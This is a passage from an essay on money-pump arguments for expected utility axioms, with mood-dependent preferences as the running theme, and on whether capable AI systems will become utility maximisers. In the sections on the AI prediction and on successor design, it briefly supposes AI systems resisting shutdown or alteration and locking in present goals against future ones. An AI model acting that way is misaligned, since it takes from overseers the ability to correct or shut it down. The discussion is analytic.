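| Gamble 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

If event 1 happens, gamble 1 gives her a cup she prefers to the one from gamble 2. Otherwise, she likes the two cups equally. She should therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. A trader can then charge her for a series of swaps that leaves her with the gamble she started with.

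An agent whose preferences change with its internal state may have no such cycle at any one time. If it prefers A to B when hungry, B to C when tired and C to A when bored, but its ranking within each state is transitive, the argument does not count against it.

A change of mood can even protect an agent with cyclic preferences, because the pump works only if the agent expects those preferences to last. The agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A paid a cent to keep A because it expected to end up with B otherwise. Suppose it knows instead that its mood will change before the last offer and that it will then prefer A to C. It would keep A at the last offer. At the middle offer it would therefore be choosing between B and A, and it would turn B down. Since it would end up with A anyway, it has no reason to pay at the first offer.

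### Independence

In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed in, so her preferences violate independence.

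Suppose she has a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. She knows that if she reaches the toss, a trader will offer her $1 million to give it up, and that she will accept. Her ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If the trader offers today to cancel that later offer for a small fee, she will pay. She could have had the same one-in-three chance of $3 million for free by refusing both offers.

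A change of mood can cause the same loss in someone who always satisfies independence. The traveller in the earlier example was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff when calm, but needed a 9/10 chance when nervous. Suppose he has a 4/5 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, and knows that he will be nervous at the airport, where someone will offer him Bangkok instead. He would accept the offer then, but while calm he prefers his lottery, so he will pay a little today to prevent the offer. Like the woman with the coin-toss ticket, he pays to stop himself making a later choice. Unlike her, he satisfies all four axioms in each mood, though his utility function changes between moods.

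Disliking unknown odds also conflicts with a version of independence. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that people with this dislike are vulnerable to a money pump under very general conditions. Suppose a woman can bet $100 on a fair coin or on whether there is life on other planets. She would rather bet on heads than on life, and on tails than on no life, because she knows the coin's odds.

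Before she settles her bets, she will learn whether the answers to the two questions match, meaning either heads and life or tails and no life. If they match, a bet on heads and a bet on life pay the same, so she will like them equally. If they don't, she must find one bet at least as good as the other.

- If she would then find life at least as good as heads, she will find it at least as good whatever she learns, although she now prefers heads.
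- If she would then find heads at least as good as life, consider the opposite bets. When the questions don't match, "no life" pays exactly when heads does, and tails pays exactly when life does. She will therefore find "no life" at least as good as tails whatever she learns, although she now prefers tails.

In either case she can foresee that she will abandon one of her present preferences, whatever the news is. Suppose she will stop preferring the bet on heads to the bet on life. A trader can charge her a small fee now to keep her bet on heads. If she refuses, he will let her find out whether the questions match and then offer her the bet on life in exchange, with a few cents added so that she is sure to accept. Because she now prefers the bet on heads, even after the fee, she pays to keep a bet she could have kept for free.

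An earlier proof about such agents assumed that they would expect to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson don't need this assumption, because the woman's payment ends the dealings. They do assume that her preferences over outcomes stay the same and only her information changes, so the result does not directly concern moods.

The last step of the proof requires only that the agent have a preference it knows will reverse, whatever the cause, so it applies to the concertgoer who paid $5 to be left alone and the traveller who paid to avoid an offer at the airport. But proving that an agent will pay is not enough to show that the agent is irrational. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from a money pump has many objections to answer. When the cause is a change of taste, one of those objections is that nothing seems wrong with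 the agent's preferences at either time.

### Continuity

Continuity is the axiom that money pumps support least well. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the second bar. Such a person will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. A trader can collect the money and almost never has to provide anything in return. But the buyer gets a lower risk of death, so there is no guaranteed loss, and Gustafsson calls this only almost a money-pump argument.

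He also mentions a decision rule that looks first at the chance of the worst outcome and considers better outcomes only to break ties. Given a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, the rule satisfies every axiom except continuity, and no series of trades can force a sure loss on an agent that follows it. An agent can therefore avoid money pumps without maximising expected utility, even if its preferences never change.

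Moods raise no special difficulty here. A man might weigh small risks against small benefits on most days but refuse every risk when terrified. Gustafsson's argument would then apply only to the preferences he has when terrified, and it would not require them to match his usual ones.

All four arguments therefore apply, with whatever force they have, to the preferences an agent holds in one state and expects to keep while the offers last. Together they support one utility function for each state, but none of them requires these functions to be the same across states.

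### Do preferences attach to moments or to whole histories?

An agent that goes round a cycle of trades might enjoy doing so. Some people in online debates about money pumps therefore argue that preferences should be between complete histories of the world, not between its states at particular moments. An agent that keeps moving from A to B to C and back, and pays each time, might rank that history above all others, in which case it would have lost nothing it wanted to keep.

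Critics of this view answer that it makes money pumps meaningless, since they involve an agent that makes several choices and has some settled view of the things it is choosing. Nobody ever faces a choice between two complete histories, and most people could not say which of two they preferred except by adding up their views about the events in them. If the ranking of histories may take any form at all, an agent could want something different at every moment without being inconsistent. (This is the problem of triviality again.)

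Defenders reply that histories can be grouped by the features an agent cares about. Suppose a man likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change shirts every Saturday and Monday. He gets what he wants each day, so nobody has exploited him. But suppose that, for next Monday, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green, and he has a voucher for a red shirt. A trader can exchange it for a yellow one, then a green one, and then charge him a dollar to get the red one back. If the man cares only about his shirts and his money, and not about the trades themselves, he has lost a dollar for nothing, even though his preferences are between histories.

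The man's weekend habit resembles the hungry diner's wish for lamb, since what he wants depends on when he will have it. Describing outcomes as histories accounts for that dependence. But if he wants a red shirt for next Monday when he is cheerful and a yellow one when he is gloomy, he ranks the same histories differently in different moods, so this description does not give him a single ranking.

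### The prediction about artificial agents

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that advanced AI systems would come to maximise expected utility because anything else would leave them open to losing resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, including in the essay that contains the earlier hospital administrator example. The prediction matters because many researchers expect that an agent that maximises a utility function would tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down or altered, whatever its goals.

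Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the case for the prediction in three steps:

- An agent that violates one of the axioms can face a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Artificial systems at least roughly as capable as humans will not be open to such losses.
- Knowing that these systems behave as if they maximise expected utility would help us predict what they will do.

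Early versions of the second step assumed that AI systems would rewrite their own code to remove weaknesses. Bales doubts that they necessarily would and uses a broader argument. Developers work to make systems more competent, keep the ones that perform best, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these practices should tend to remove that vulnerability.

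### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both connect certain axioms with expected utility, but neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The closest result is the complete class theorem, which concerns policies for choosing actions based on what an agent observes. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible situation a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

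That leaves arguments like Gustafsson's, which depend on premises about how agents choose. Thornley thinks an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

Suppose the woman with the apple follows this rule. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down a free orange, so she will not take the orange and pay a cent. If she reaches the second, she has already turned down the apple minus one cent, so she will not take the apple minus two cents. If she turns down the first offer, she can end up only with the apple or the orange for free, so she has no reason to pay.

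Thornley also argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. If its strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. Turning down A could then have led only to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

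In 2023, Petersen proposed a choice rule that also protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues draw on Thornley, Bales and Petersen to argue that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility.

Thornley's proof fails for an agent whose moods change between choices. When the concertgoer buys a ticket for $55, she turns down the chance to keep the $55. The rule would then forbid her to sell it for $45, which would save her from the money pump. But by the time the offer comes she is low and prefers the $45 to the ticket, so following the rule would mean acting against her present preference. For her, the rule is a form of resolute choice and is open to the same objections. An agent can follow the rule without sacrifice only when it has no preference to override.

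### Answers to Thornley

Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which an agent carries out its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this rule would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doubts that rationality does. The woman's only reason not to plan on paying a cent for the orange at the fourth offer was that she could have had it for free. By then that chance has gone, and she does not prefer the apple, so it is hard to see why taking the orange would be irrational.

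This is a serious objection to the claim that she must follow the rule. It has less force against Thornley, who is discussing what capable agents will do. An agent may follow a rule that rationality permits but doesn't require, and a rule that lets it avoid bad outcomes without giving anything up is an obvious candidate.

Another critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. Let P(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose these payments never add up to more than zero over a round trip. Then if the agent would pay to go from x to y, and from y to z, it would not go back from z to x unless someone paid it. Thornley replied that this rules out only cycles, which is not enough to show that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes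 completeness, because P gives the agent a single price for every move.

The critic also pointed out that P leaves no room for the agent to change over time. The concertgoer needs one such function for each mood. When elated she would pay $60 for a ticket and would need $60 to part with it, so a round trip adds up to zero. When low she would pay $40 and need $40, which again adds up to zero. But if she buys while elated and sells while low, the total is

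60 − 40 = 20.

A trader could take this $20 from her in each cycle. The theorem applies to her within each mood, but not across the two.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording. The critic thought it reasonable to leave some assumptions out when describing a theorem in plain English, and agreed that coherence alone cannot show that AI is dangerous. A case for danger must also explain why an AI system would have goals in the first place. Bales suspects, without arguing for it in detail, that the money pump for completeness succeeds for modeling how AI systems behave. Wentworth's contracts between subagents could be another route to completeness, though they may be unenforceable between moods that take turns.

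### Is immunity worth its cost?

Bales concludes that all three steps fail as they stand, though weaker versions might survive. The first fails because capable systems might violate continuity. He imagines an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. He sees no reason to rule out capable systems like this.

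His objections to the second step bear more directly on shifting preferences. Democracies compete with other states for wealth and power, yet their governments' preferences change with the party in office. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Company boards also face strong competition, and they can have cyclic preferences whenever they vote by majority. Both institutions have survived, so being exploitable in principle may do them little harm, or may bring benefits that outweigh the harm.

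To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone would have to know them, want to take advantage of them, and have something suitable to trade. Anyone who met these conditions could often use other methods. Fraudsters deceive people, employers can use economic power over workers, and states threaten other states, whether or not the victims have inconsistent preferences. An AI system that satisfied every axiom of expected utility would still be vulnerable to a trader who understood the stock market better than it did.

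Making a system immune to exploitation also takes effort that developers could instead put into improving its knowledge of finance. If the system distinguishes enough possible states of the world, choosing exactly as an expected utility maximiser would is computationally intractable, although the system may be able to come close. More intelligent agents may also find consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans do to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because humans have more complicated preferences.

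Another problem arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it must drop at least one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

A system with moods would face a similar problem. If an artificial concertgoer could permanently fix its valuation of tickets, it would choose $60 while elated and $40 while low. Either choice would end the money pump, but in each mood the system would object to the choice it would make in the other. It might still make the change, because the valuation it held when it acted would become permanent. Its motive would be to protect its present goals from its future ones, which is also what leads an agent to guard its shutdown button.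 A system could have this motive even if it had never met a trader.

Bales thinks a weaker prediction is more plausible, namely that pressure to be competent will push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where others are likely to exploit them. For a system with shifting preferences, this pressure need not produce a single utility function. The system could learn not to buy anything it expects to sell back at a loss, or to wait a day before it trades. Either habit would stop the ticket pump, even though the system's valuations would still change with its moods.

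The third step fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function unless there is a limit on what the function may include. Bales therefore thinks researchers need evidence about the goals AI systems are likely to have, which they might get by studying how current systems learn. Once they have that evidence, they may learn more from the goals than from expected utility theory.

### What a test would have to show

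Researchers could look for money pumps in existing AI systems, but inconsistent answers alone would not be enough to show one. Suppose a language model prices a concert ticket at $60 after reading a cheerful story and at $40 after a sad one. This would resemble the film experiments on people, in which each participant named one price in one mood. The model might have treated the story as information about the concert, or it might have been playing a character who would pay that much.

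To demonstrate a pump, an experimenter would have to let the model keep what it bought, change its state, and then get it to sell at a loss. The ticket would also have to be worth the same to the model whichever story it had read. Even then, the result would show only that the model was naive. To meet Gustafsson's standard, the experimenter would have to describe all the offers in advance, including the changes of state, and the model would have to lose money anyway. A gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices would be even weaker evidence, because the choices might be consistent with one another.

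Developers also have some control over what kind of agent they build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but do not fit a single utility function overall. If incomplete preferences can be safe from exploitation, as Thornley and Petersen argue, such a system could avoid it without becoming a general maximiser. That protection is less certain for a system whose preferences change from one context to the next, as the musician's did between seasons.
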